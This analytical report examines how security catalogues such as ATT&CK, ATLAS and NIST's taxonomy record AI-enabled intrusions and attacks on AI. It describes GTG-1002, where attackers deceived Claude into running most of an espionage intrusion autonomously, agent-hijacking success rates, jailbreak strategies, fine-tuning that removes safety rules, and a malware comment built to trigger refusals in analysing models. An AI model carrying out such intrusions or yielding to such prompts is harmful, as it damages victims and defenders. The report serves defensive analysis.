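| ATLAS | October 2023 | 13 months |
| NIST's taxonomy | January 2024 | 16 months |
| CWE | November 2024 | 26 months |
| ATT&CK | October 2026 | 49 months |

ATT&CK mentioned prompt injection before it had a separate entry. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that version 19 added an entry on invisible text characters, which notes that some attackers use them to hide prompt injections in emails and documents. An analyst could have found this in April 2026, but only by looking up that method of concealment.

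The observation rule probably doesn't explain the whole delay. CWE lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, and it still took more than two years to add prompt injection. MITRE had also listed it in ATLAS since 2023, so there was less reason to hurry with ATT&CK. The twice-yearly release schedule can explain at most about six of the 49 months.

It is also unclear what finally changed. In July 2026, ATLAS still rated indirect prompt injection as "demonstrated" rather than "realized". Three months later, MITRE added it to ATT&CK, which has a stricter rule for inclusion. The most likely explanation is that the ATLAS rating was out of date, because CrowdStrike had already reported attackers injecting malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. There may also have been a new incident in between, or MITRE may have used its discretion.

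Defenders of the rule can point out that the delay may have done little harm. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported in August that OWASP had again put prompt injection at the top of its list despite few incidents. A security team that focused on stolen passwords rather than prompt injection in 2023 and 2024 probably made the right choice.

The number of known incidents depends partly on the catalogue, which weakens this defence. Until October 2026, an analyst who found a planted instruction in an email had no ATT&CK technique to tag it with, and companies that searched only for ATT&CK techniques didn't look for planted instructions. Some attacks must therefore have gone unreported, although nobody knows how many.

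MITRE has been much quicker to cover attackers who use AI than attacks on AI systems. Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign in November 2025, and version 19 of ATT&CK included it five months later. ATT&CK already had entries for most of what the attackers did, so MITRE could record the campaign without first deciding whether to admit a new kind of attack. A company that gave its payroll clerk an AI email assistant in 2025 could have read about indirect prompt injection in ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy or CWE, but ATT&CK, which its security team probably knew best, had no entry for it.

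## Whether attackers who use AI do things the catalogues cannot record

ATT&CK already had entries for most of what the attackers did in the GTG-1002 campaign, but people disagree about whether those entries capture what made the campaign dangerous.

One side holds that AI only makes known techniques faster and cheaper. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, states this view plainly in its 2026 alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. The alert covers ready-made software, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, that lets AI agents run stages of an intrusion. By November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks and concluded that they "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" attackers use or the flaws attackers target.

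The other side holds that the way an agent links techniques into a whole operation is itself new. Guru and colleagues, who studied a year of misuse of Anthropic's models, argue that ATT&CK cannot record it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls intrusions with the same frameworks a "new paradigm".

The two sides agree on more than these phrases suggest. CISA adds that the frameworks let attackers reach more organisations and try more varied attack paths, and Guru and colleagues matched every action they observed to an existing ATT&CK category. They disagree about whether a threat record needs to show speed, scale and autonomy as well as techniques.

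### What a list of techniques leaves out

Suppose two criminals commit the payroll fraud, one by hand and the other with an AI agent. Both phish a clerk's password, log in as her and change the employees' bank details, so an analyst would record Phishing, Valid Accounts and Financial Theft for each.

| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK techniques | 3 | 3 |
| Companies attacked | 1 | 40 |
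| Time from login to changed bank details | 5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Criminal's own working time | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Companies per hour of the criminal's time | 0.125 | 20 |

The second criminal attacks 160 times as many companies per hour of work, yet the list of techniques is the same.

The missing information matters to the employer. If its security team reviews unusual logins every four hours, the team will see the first criminal's login before the bank details change. It will probably see the second criminal's login too late, even though the same detection rule raised the same alert. To stop the agent, the employer would need a system that locks the account automatically.

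This gap is older than AI. ATT&CK has the same phishing entry for a criminal who sends ten emails and one who sends ten million. Worms have also spread from machine to machine without supervision since the 1980s. But a worm mostly repeats the steps its author wrote, whereas an AI agent can look at what it has found and choose the next step. Guru and colleagues want a record of whether a person or the agent made that choice.

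### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The most detailed evidence comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done and mapped the techniques in these summaries to version 18 of ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.

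Most attackers used Claude to prepare tools and hide them. Far fewer used it to move around inside a network.

| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Impairing the victim's defences | 54.9% |
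| Lateral movement (getting from one machine to others) | 6.5% |

Four tactics that mostly come late in an attack (impact, exfiltration, privilege escalation and lateral movement) together made up only 8.7% of the observations.

These figures describe what people asked Claude to do, which may be only part of what they did. A criminal who has Claude write malware and then explores the victim's network by hand appears in the data only as a malware developer. Anthropic may also have banned some accounts before their owners reached the later stages of an attack.

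The ranking of tactics also depends partly on the version of ATT&CK. Defence evasion was the largest tactic in the study, but MITRE had already split it in two by the time Guru and colleagues published. Anyone who repeats the study with a newer version will have to recalculate the shares before comparing them.

The perfect fit with ATT&CK is weaker evidence for CISA's side than it looks. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough detail to map, and then searched the summaries for tactics, techniques and procedures. The analysts could easily have left out any action that has no ATT&CK entry, or filed it under the nearest match.

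### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact.

The score adds these parts, while traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Suppose each part is worth up to 10 points, and an attacker who clearly intends harm (8) gets Claude to write working malware (7) but has no known victim (0). Multiplying gives 0, the same score as somebody who had done nothing, while adding gives 15 out of 30. Anthropic wants to catch such people before they have a victim, so adding suits its purposes. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether the attack will succeed.

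The number of techniques was a poor guide to both the score and skill. Its correlation with the score was 0.27, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Scores were much the same whether accounts used Claude Code, the chat interface or the API.

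Over the year, the share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but the mix changed. Account discovery (looking for user accounts inside a network) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving from preparation towards live operations, without having to become more skilled.

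That is plausible, but the higher scores could have other causes. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Claude also improved during the year. Because the score includes the model's contribution, scores could have risen even for attackers who made the same requests as before.

The study also reports that the number of attackers using AI has grown, but these accounts cannot show that. Analysts selected them for the quality of their records, so the sample is weak evidence of how many attackers use AI. It also excludes everyone who used another company's model or ran one on their own hardware.

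### The campaign with a score of 100

Guru and colleagues base much of their case against measuring risk by counting techniques on GTG-1002, the espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which is comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

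These attackers differed from others in what they had built around the model. They ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and used the Model Context Protocol to connect it to freely available hacking tools. Other attackers mostly asked Claude for code or advice, but here Claude ran the commands, examined the results and decided what to do next. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' memo *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group tricked Claude into believing it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

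Guru and colleagues conclude that the scaffolding around a model will increasingly distinguish dangerous attackers from the rest. They expect attackers' techniques to become less informative as more people use AI to carry out the same techniques.

But the contrast between 100 points and 30 techniques partly reflects how the score is calculated. One of its three parts is the model's contribution, so an operation in which Claude did most of the work will score highly on that part whether or not autonomy made it more harmful. Guru and colleagues checked whether the attackers' technical skill was driving the results by removing it from the score, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. They do not report the same check for the model's contribution, which is the part that matters here.

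The outcome is better evidence than the score. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries while an agent did most of the work. Still, this is one campaign by a state-sponsored group that might have broken into some of the same targets with human operators.

### The same campaign in MITRE's record

MITRE's ATT&CK entry for GTG-1002 lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, each with a sentence about how the attackers used it. Under Automated Collection, MITRE records that Claude Code collected and processed large volumes of data without human direction. Under Exfiltration Over Web Service, it records that the attackers reviewed and approved a summary of the data before it left the network.

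So the record does contain information about autonomy, including that the agent had more freedom at one step than at another, but only in its prose description. The Automated Collection category does not capture this, because an analyst would also use it for a simple script that copies every spreadsheet it finds. The enterprise part of ATT&CK now has 57 campaigns, by MITRE's count, and comparing their autonomy would mean reading the descriptions one by one.

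The two mappings of this campaign also show how much mapping depends on judgement. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques, including the use of SSH (a standard way to control another computer remotely), the exploitation of remote services and the archiving of stolen data. None of these three is among MITRE's 26. The first two are ways of moving between machines, known as lateral movement. MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement, but a search of ATT&CK for either technique would miss the campaign.

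The difference has ordinary causes. MITRE warns that its campaign pages list only techniques that appear in public reporting, whereas Anthropic had its own logs. MITRE also filed the attackers' documentation under Generate Content, which did not exist in the version that Guru and colleagues used. Even so, two competent teams' totals for the same campaign differ by four, which is also the average difference between the least and most skilled attackers in Anthropic's data. This is another reason not to read much into small differences in technique counts.

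### The Mexican breach

In October 2026, MITRE added a second prominent case to ATT&CK, the breach of Mexican government systems by an attacker who used Claude Code and GPT. MITRE calls it "AI-assisted" in the release notes, but named the GTG-1002 record "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign". The two terms suggest different degrees of autonomy, but neither is part of a scale that analysts could use to sort campaigns.

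It is also unclear how much the cases differed. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, discusses reports on the Mexican breach and on later activity that it tracks under another name. The attackers in those reports used several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1, to troubleshoot problems. This suggests that a person was working at the keyboard and asking for help. But Claude Code can also run commands, and an analyst would need the session logs to know how often the attacker used it to do so.

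Trend Micro, a security company, found a related difficulty when it tracked two campaigns that used agentic AI against governments and financial organisations in several Latin American countries. Both used well-known tools such as Chisel and Impacket, and their tactics were strikingly similar. Trend Micro still judged that separate groups ran them, mainly because one worked in Spanish and the other in Portuguese.

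The familiar tools support CISA's view that the techniques have not changed. The similarity between the groups gives some support to the opposing view, because analysts could hardly have used a list of techniques to tell them apart. Similar models may have given both groups similar advice. But attackers shared popular free tools long before they had AI, so two campaigns are too few to show that AI caused the overlap.

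### The Black Hat findings

Much of the wider evidence suggests that AI accelerates familiar methods. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research published around Black Hat USA, a large security conference, in August 2026. Stolen credentials, phishing, exposed services and misconfigured systems were still central risks. In one set of findings, 75% of completed investigations involved identity or privilege. The payroll fraud would fall into this group because it depends on logging in as the clerk.

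In the same research, some attackers took less than 30 minutes to reach another machine after breaking into the first, an interval called breakout time. A company whose analysts take an hour to look at an alert would be too late to stop that spread, even if its detection rules covered every technique the intruder used.

Defenders at Unit 42 ran an AI system called NOVA on 3,915 open-source projects for two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, or more than 200 a day. Of these, 99.4% had not been reported before. This shows how quickly AI can find flaws, but not that criminals were finding them at that rate. A flaw is of the same kind whether NOVA or a person finds it, so the scale of the discovery would not require new entries in a catalogue.

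Security companies produced much of this research, and they usually sort investigations into categories they already have. This partly explains why they find that most intrusions involve familiar methods. But it is unlikely to account for a share as high as 75%, because investigators would have noticed if agents had mostly abandoned stolen passwords for something unfamiliar.

More recent cases show larger changes in speed and staffing. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's research in which attackers' agents compromised a cloud resource and then planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Italy's cybersecurity agency saw attacks by a team of six agents. One agent assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while the other five gathered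 information, mapped targets, found vulnerabilities, broke in and maintained access. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours, without human help.

Each job in the Italian case has a place in ATT&CK, except perhaps the coordinator's. Assigning tasks and reviewing results serves every tactic, so it doesn't fit neatly under any one. A human team leader does the same work, and ATT&CK has never needed an entry for one. The practical difference is that a criminal had to recruit a human team, while the AI frameworks are free. They still take some skill to run, and Ian Gray, vice-president of intelligence at the security company Flashpoint, told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors.

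Speed can also help the defender. Zorz (2026) points out in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers who use these frameworks trade stealth for speed. This may be consistent with Anthropic's data, in which evasion was the most common tactic, because much of that evasion consisted of disguising malicious code beforehand. An agent can carry well-disguised malware and still be conspicuous because it makes hundreds of access attempts in a minute. A security team would want to know whether an intruder is stealthy or conspicuous, but the technique list does not record this.

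### What a field for autonomy would add

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add "cross-cutting categories" to ATT&CK for agentic and autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how the framework could change. MITRE's entries for querying chatbots and generating content don't meet this request, because each covers a single use of AI. A new technique such as "AI orchestration" would not work well either, since it would have to appear under nearly every tactic.

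A field that analysts fill in alongside each technique would be simpler. It could have five values:

| Value | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person carries out the step with material or advice from AI | A criminal sends an email that a chatbot wrote |
| Single step | AI carries out a step that a person ordered | An agent scans a network and reports back |
| Linked steps with approval | AI chooses its next steps, but a person approves important ones | GTG-1002 |
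| Linked steps without approval | AI chooses and carries out the steps after a person starts it | The six agents in Italy |
| Unknown | The evidence does not show who chose the step | Many cases that only the victim has examined |

A checkbox for "attacker used AI" would be much less useful. About 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude Code, an agentic tool, so analysts would tick the box for most of them as well as for GTG-1002. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, already assumes that all attackers use AI in some capacity. If he is right, analysts would soon tick it for every attacker.

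A percentage would mislead in a different way. Suppose an agent runs 95 commands and a person makes 5 decisions, so the agent accounts for 95% of the actions. If the agent splits each command into ten smaller ones, its share rises to 99.5%, although the person makes the same five decisions. This makes the estimate of 80 to 90% for GTG-1002 hard to compare with other campaigns. A record of which decisions people made, such as choosing the targets or approving the theft of data, would be more informative.

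Victims often have trouble telling how autonomous an attack was. A server log shows that a command ran at 2:14 in the morning, but usually not whether a person or a model chose it. The model's developer may know, as Anthropic did, but no developer will have logs from an attacker who runs a downloaded model privately. Many records would therefore list autonomy as "unknown", and the rest would come disproportionately from companies that monitor their users closely.

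Speed and scale are easier to record. Victims can often work out when an intruder first got in, reached a second machine and began to take data, and investigators can count the organisations that one campaign attacked. ATT&CK's campaign pages would be a sensible place for these figures. MITRE defines a campaign as intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives, so each page already describes a whole operation. Adding a field to these pages would not change the list of techniques or require companies to revise their detection rules.

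### Data that could settle the dispute

Investigators could test whether autonomy matters by comparing intrusions that used the same techniques against similar organisations, some controlled by humans and some by AI agents. They would need to know how long each intrusion took, how many victims it had, how much damage it did and whether the defenders stopped it. If the agents did more damage even at the same speed, the catalogues would be missing something that defenders need. If speed explained the whole difference, a field for autonomy would add little beyond timestamps.

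The claim that agents link techniques in new ways concerns the order of the steps, so it needs a different test. Researchers could compare the sequences of steps in human and agent intrusions and look for paths that people rarely or never take. CISA's remark about a greater variety of attack paths suggests that they might find some, but it could equally mean that agents keep going until they have tried every familiar path.

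Both tests need timestamps from victims and logs from several model developers, because one company's banned users are too narrow a sample. At least two teams should map each case independently, so readers can see how often the teams disagree. The teams should also list everything they could not match to a catalogue entry. Anthropic could start that list now, because it already has summaries of 832 accounts.

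## Whether the catalogues cover the known attacks on AI

Researchers have listed some of the attacks on AI that the catalogues leave out. They measure coverage by collecting a reference set of known attacks, looking each one up in a catalogue and dividing the number of matches by the total. The percentage is less objective than it looks because it depends heavily on which attacks are in the set and how close a match has to be.

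The share of attacks that a catalogue covers depends on which attacks a researcher counts and how they divide them. Suppose a catalogue has only two entries, evasion and poisoning, and a researcher tests it with four attacks on a company's spam filter: rewording an email, giving emails false labels, copying the filter by querying it, and flooding the mail server with requests. The catalogue covers the first two, or 50%. If the researcher drops the flood because it would take down any server, coverage rises to 67%. If they then split false labels into those that let spam through and those that block genuine email, coverage rises to 75%.

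### Sixteen attacks in two catalogues

*Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI safety institute, compares its list of attacks with NIST's 2025 taxonomy and with ATLAS. The list has 11 main classes, one of which, gathering information about training data, is divided into six, giving 16 attacks to look up.

| Attack | Match in NIST's taxonomy | Match in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Model Extraction | Extract ML Model |
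| Membership inference | Membership Inference | Infer Training Data Membership |
| Attribute inference | Reconstruction | None |
| Property inference | Property Inference | None |
| Model inversion | Reconstruction | Invert ML Model |
| Data reconstruction | Reconstruction | Invert ML Model |
| Data extraction | Data Extraction | LLM Data Leakage |
| Model poisoning | Model Poisoning | Poison ML Model and others |
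| Data poisoning | Five entries | Poison Training Data and others |
| Evasion | Evasion, Black-box Evasion | Evade ML Model and others |
| Energy-latency | Energy-latency | Cost Harvesting, Craft Adversarial Data |
| Prompt stealing | Data Extraction | None |
| Prompt injection | Six entries | Four entries |
| Code injection | None | Unsafe ML Artifacts, Inject Payload |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | None | None |
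| Rowhammer | Model Extraction | None |

An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make a model do as much computation as possible. Code injection hides an ordinary program in a model file, and the program runs when somebody loads the model. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until bits in the neighbouring rows flip.

NIST's taxonomy matches 14 of the 16 attacks and ATLAS matches 11. But other ways of counting the same table are just as reasonable:

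| Way of counting | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 attacks, any match | 14 (88%) | 11 (69%) |
| The eleven main classes | 9 (82%) | 8 (73%) |
| All 16 attacks, but each entry can match only one of them | 10 (63%) | 10 (63%) |

The gap between the catalogues shrinks when attacks are counted by main class, because attribute and property inference become part of a larger class that ATLAS partly covers. The gap disappears in the last row because several attacks match the same NIST entry. NIST's reconstruction entry, for example, matches three attacks.

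Some of the shared matches are also imprecise. An attacker can use Rowhammer to learn a model's parameters, which is a kind of model extraction, or to change them, which is closer to poisoning. An analyst who filed the second case under Model Extraction would wrongly record it as theft.

The guide's list naturally covers everything in its own reference set, so looking up NIST's entries in it is a fairer test. The comparison uses 22 of the 23 numbers in NIST's index, so the guide's eleven classes cover about 96% of the attacks that NIST lists.

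All these figures give a rare laboratory attack the same weight as a common one. If a company recorded 1,000 attacks on its AI systems and 980 were of kinds that ATLAS matches, ATLAS would cover 98% of those attacks, compared with 69% of the kinds of attack in the table. Nobody has good enough records to calculate the share of attacks covered for companies in general.

### The five missing attacks in a newer ATLAS

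The July 2026 release of ATLAS still has no separate entry for any of the five attacks that the guide found missing. But the descriptions of other entries mention some of them:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Closest text in the July 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out a hidden detail about someone in the training data, such as a patient's diagnosis | Invert AI Model mentions reconstructing data on "sensitive features" |
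| Property inference | Learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a disease | Infer Training Data Membership also covers "global characteristics" of the data |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further so that it drops its safety rules | Poison AI Model and LLM Jailbreak both mention fine-tuning |
| Prompt stealing | Works out from a model's output which prompt produced it | Extract LLM System Prompt covers only the developer's instructions |
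| Rowhammer | Flips bits in the memory that holds the model | Poison AI Model mentions changing weights directly, but not through hardware |

If a mention in a description counts as a match, ATLAS also covers attribute inference, property inference and adversarial fine-tuning, which brings it to 14 of the 16 attacks, level with NIST; if an attack needs its own entry, ATLAS's count is unchanged. MITRE's file gives only the date each entry last changed, so it is unclear whether MITRE added these mentions after the comparison or the guide overlooked them.

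A catalogue's mention of an attack is enough for an analyst who only needs somewhere to file a case, but it is less useful to a hospital choosing a defence. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, protects patients against membership inference but does much less against property inference, which seeks information about the whole group. A hospital that treated the combined ATLAS entry as one problem might think differential privacy had solved both.

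Adversarial fine-tuning fits two entries. Poison AI Model covers further training that changes a model's behaviour, and LLM Jailbreak covers fine-tuning that reduces refusals. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safety rules fits both. The descriptions contain no rule for choosing between them, so two analysts could record the same attack differently.

Comparisons like this also go out of date quickly. Two of the 22 ATLAS identifiers the guide cites, for publishing poisoned datasets and poisoned models, are no longer in the July 2026 file. MITRE now covers both under a new technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts. MITRE has also renamed a third identifier from Inject Payload to Modify AI Model Architecture. A program that relied on the old table would miss two entries and might classify malicious code as a change to a model's architecture.

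### Agents as the reference set

The guide appeared in 2025, before MITRE added most of its entries on agents. ATLAS does better if those newer entries are the reference set. Of the 27 entries that apply only to agents, eight concern finding, reading or changing an agent's settings, and none of the guide's eleven classes clearly matches them. The guide therefore covers at most 19 of the 27, or 70%.

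That is not entirely a fault in the guide, because it classifies kinds of attack rather than every step of an operation. Reading an agent's settings to find out which tools it has may do no harm by itself, but an attacker could learn from them that the payroll company's email assistant can open salary files. A security team would want a record of that step.

Loose matches are also a problem for attacks on agents. ATLAS has an entry for making an agent destroy data with its own tools. The nearest entry in NIST's 2025 taxonomy is "Compromising connected resources", which is listed under privacy. If an attacker got the email assistant to delete the salary files without reading them, this match would correctly identify the route but misclassify the harm as a privacy breach. NIST's November 2026 draft has a separate index of attacks on agents, so a coverage figure based on the 2025 edition is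 a poor guide to the draft's coverage.

### Hardware attacks under ATT&CK's headings

Rowhammer is one of many attacks that reach a model through the hardware or software that runs it. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tried to place these attacks in ATT&CK as part of a study of compound AI systems, in which several models work together with databases, software libraries and different kinds of processor.

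One of their examples combines several attacks. An attacker uses prompt injection to trigger a bug in a software library. The bug makes the computer access the same part of its memory repeatedly, which flips bits in the model's weights stored next to it (a Rowhammer attack). The altered model then misclassifies objects. Rowhammer normally requires a program on the victim's machine, but here the attacker only needs to be able to send a prompt.

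Banerjee and colleagues arranged such attacks in a grid. The columns use eight of ATT&CK's tactics, most of them merged in pairs such as Collection and Exfiltration. The rows show how much access the attacker needs, from remote use of the software to physical possession of the machine.

They found a column for every attack, but partly by stretching the meaning of the headings. They put misclassification and denial of service under Collection and Exfiltration, although neither involves taking data. ATT&CK puts stopping a service under Impact. Their Impact column instead records whether an attack violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, which is closer to how NIST classifies attackers' goals.

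The grid shows that ATT&CK's tactics are broad enough for these attacks, but not that ATT&CK has matching techniques, because Banerjee and colleagues filled the columns with attacks from research papers and vulnerability records. An analyst could classify the flipped weights under ATT&CK's general technique for manipulating data, but that technique would not help anyone look for Rowhammer.

The general catalogues better cover the flaws that make such attacks possible. Banerjee and colleagues searched public vulnerability records for the software used in AI systems. Common causes of leaked data included reading past the end of a block of memory, using memory after releasing it, and weak access controls. CWE has long had entries for all of these. A coverage test limited to its AI entries would greatly understate how useful CWE is to an AI developer.

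Tests that look up one attack at a time also can't show how well a catalogue records a combination of attacks. Prompt injection, the library bug and the altered weights might each have an entry somewhere, but an investigator would still need to record that one led to the next.

### What a detection tool needs besides an entry

A catalogue entry describes a kind of attack so that security teams can look for it, but a detection tool also needs signs of particular attacks, known as indicators of compromise. For ordinary malware, these include the addresses of attackers' servers and the hashes of malicious files, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents.

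Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed the sources available for AI systems and found large gaps. They consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature, but neither provides ready-to-use indicators. Their table of known malicious model files lists four, from two repositories. They want researchers to define new indicators for AI, such as suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in a dataset or altered training scripts.

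Suppose the payroll company downloads a model for its email assistant. Its security software can calculate the file's hash and compare it with those of known malicious models. But if the attacker changes a single weight, an ordinary hash will be different, and the software will find no match.

Krawczyk and colleagues suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar codes. If a known malicious model had the code 10110010 and the download had 10110110, the codes would differ in one of eight positions, which might be close enough for a warning. But developers often make small, harmless changes to public models. A legitimate variant could be as close to the malicious model as another malicious one is, so the company would still have to investigate the match.

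The data on prompt injection is also uneven, although all the main catalogues now include this attack. Krawczyk and colleagues report an assessment of eleven datasets by the security company HiddenLayer, which recommended four, advised caution with two and rejected five. One rejected dataset has 602,000 examples but no labels showing which are attacks. A company that trained a detector on such data might appear to cover prompt injection but have a detector that often raises false alarms.

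Incident records have a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for an attacker's intent and the technical cause of a failure, but contributors often leave them empty, so analysts often can't tell which incidents were attacks. AVID, the vulnerability collection, shows only ten reports of concrete cases. Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that AI still has no widely accepted standard for classifying weaknesses, despite the work of MITRE, OWASP and others.

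### New attacks within a known class

Even a catalogue with an entry for every kind of attack would not show how well a defence works. For example, in NIST's tests of agent hijacking through indirect prompt injection, published in January 2025, the strongest newly designed attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already known.

A catalogue with an entry for indirect prompt injection covered the new attacks as fully as the old ones. Suppose the payroll company had tested its email assistant with 100 known attacks, 11 had succeeded, and it might have accepted that risk. If an attacker then matched the success rate of the new attacks, 81 out of 100 would succeed, and the company's analysts would file them under the same heading as the old ones.

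The difference may arise partly because developers can train their models to resist published attacks but not ones that nobody has written yet. The testers could also design attacks around a particular system, which is more work than many criminals would do, so the 81% figure is not a forecast for every agent. Still, the result is a good reason to report, for each class, both how often known attacks succeed and how often new ones do after skilled testers have had time to design them.

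### What NIST's proof says about fixed defences

A company could respond to such tests by adding a rule against each new attack, hoping to eventually complete the list. NIST's June 2026 result addresses whether such a list could ever be complete. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy, wrote the proof. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

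Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. The operator has a policy that blocks certain prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because anybody can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text, such as a question about the weather. The argument then has four steps:

1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
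2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A search program could then go through all the prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted a pair, and output that prompt.
3. The search program would be short. It consists of a fixed piece of code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If n is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program takes about 10,020.
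4. So a program of about 10,020 bits would output a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any of these prompts, although it is true of infinitely many.

A second theorem applies the same reasoning to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. An operator could in principle test every possible prompt, but there are far too many. Even a 20-character prompt made only of lower-case letters and spaces has about 4 × 10²⁸ possible forms. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than a trillion years.

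Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, and NIST says that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against such prompts. The four steps don't establish this without the further assumption that the system has to answer useful requests and cannot always distinguish them from harmful ones. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Also, a filter that refused every prompt would be a finite set of rules that no prompt would get past.

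That assumption is reasonable, and Vassilev gives good examples. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Attackers can also hide their intent in a poem, a role-play or a conversation that gradually becomes harmful. This ambiguity, along with results like the rise from 11% to 81%, supports the practical case against fixed defences at least as much as the theorem does.

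The proof does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works. NIST recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

### Whether the proof makes taxonomies incomplete

A taxonomy is incomplete if some attacks fit none of its classes. Vassilev's theorems do not address this kind of incompleteness, which is different from the kind in Gödel's theorem about what a formal system can prove.

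A single class can have infinitely many members. The class "jailbreak", for example, includes prompts that nobody has written yet. If attackers wrote a million new jailbreaks next year, the taxonomy's coverage of jailbreaks would not change.

A more detailed catalogue would be harder to keep up to date. The ATLAS entry for jailbreaks lists nine common strategies, including role-play, encoding a request and asking for a strict output format, and MITRE says there are others. If MITRE gave each strategy its own sub-technique, it would probably never finish, because attackers keep inventing new ones. Keeping them in one entry avoids that problem, but analysts then can't use the technique number to count how often attackers use a particular strategy, such as role-play.

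New classes of attack are more likely to come from changes in AI systems than from new wordings of prompts. For example, MITRE needed a new entry once chatbots had a memory that attackers could tamper with. A theorem about prompts and guardrails can't be used to predict which feature developers will add next.

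## Attacks with mixed roles and harm without an attacker

Even with a catalogue that lists every known attack, an analyst may be unsure where to file a case in which AI has more than one role or there is no attacker.

Some mixed cases are easy to classify once an analyst separates the steps. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) mentions a compromised software package that delivered a program for stealing passwords, cloud keys and the settings of AI agents. At that stage, the settings are just stolen data. An attack on AI begins only if the thief later uses them to take over an agent. The article's main subject, malware containing a prompt meant to disrupt AI analysis, is harder to classify.

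### A malicious script with a message for AI

UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that has often targeted transport and energy companies, used a malicious script against a target in Ukraine. The script was mainly meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, which the group uses to deliver more malware. The Slovak security company ESET found that the group had also added a comment, which is text in the code that has no effect when the script runs.

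The comment was aimed at AI models that defenders use to examine suspicious files. It raises a dangerous subject that these models normally refuse to help with. According to ESET, the aim was to draw a model's attention to that subject so it would stop analysing the rest of the code. The technique is called GuardBreaker.

This is close to a reverse jailbreak, because the comment is meant to make a model refuse a request it would normally answer. If it works, the model has applied its safety rules too readily instead of breaking them.

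NIST's taxonomy defines prompt injection by its mechanism, the mixing of untrusted text with instructions. The comment relies on that mechanism, so the label fits, though the name is slightly awkward because the model doesn't obey an instruction from the attacker.

| Scheme | The comment | The rest of the script |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Indirect Prompt Injection, under availability or integrity | Outside the taxonomy |
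| ATLAS, July 2026 | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, and Evade AI Model | Outside its main subject, because the script installs ordinary malware |
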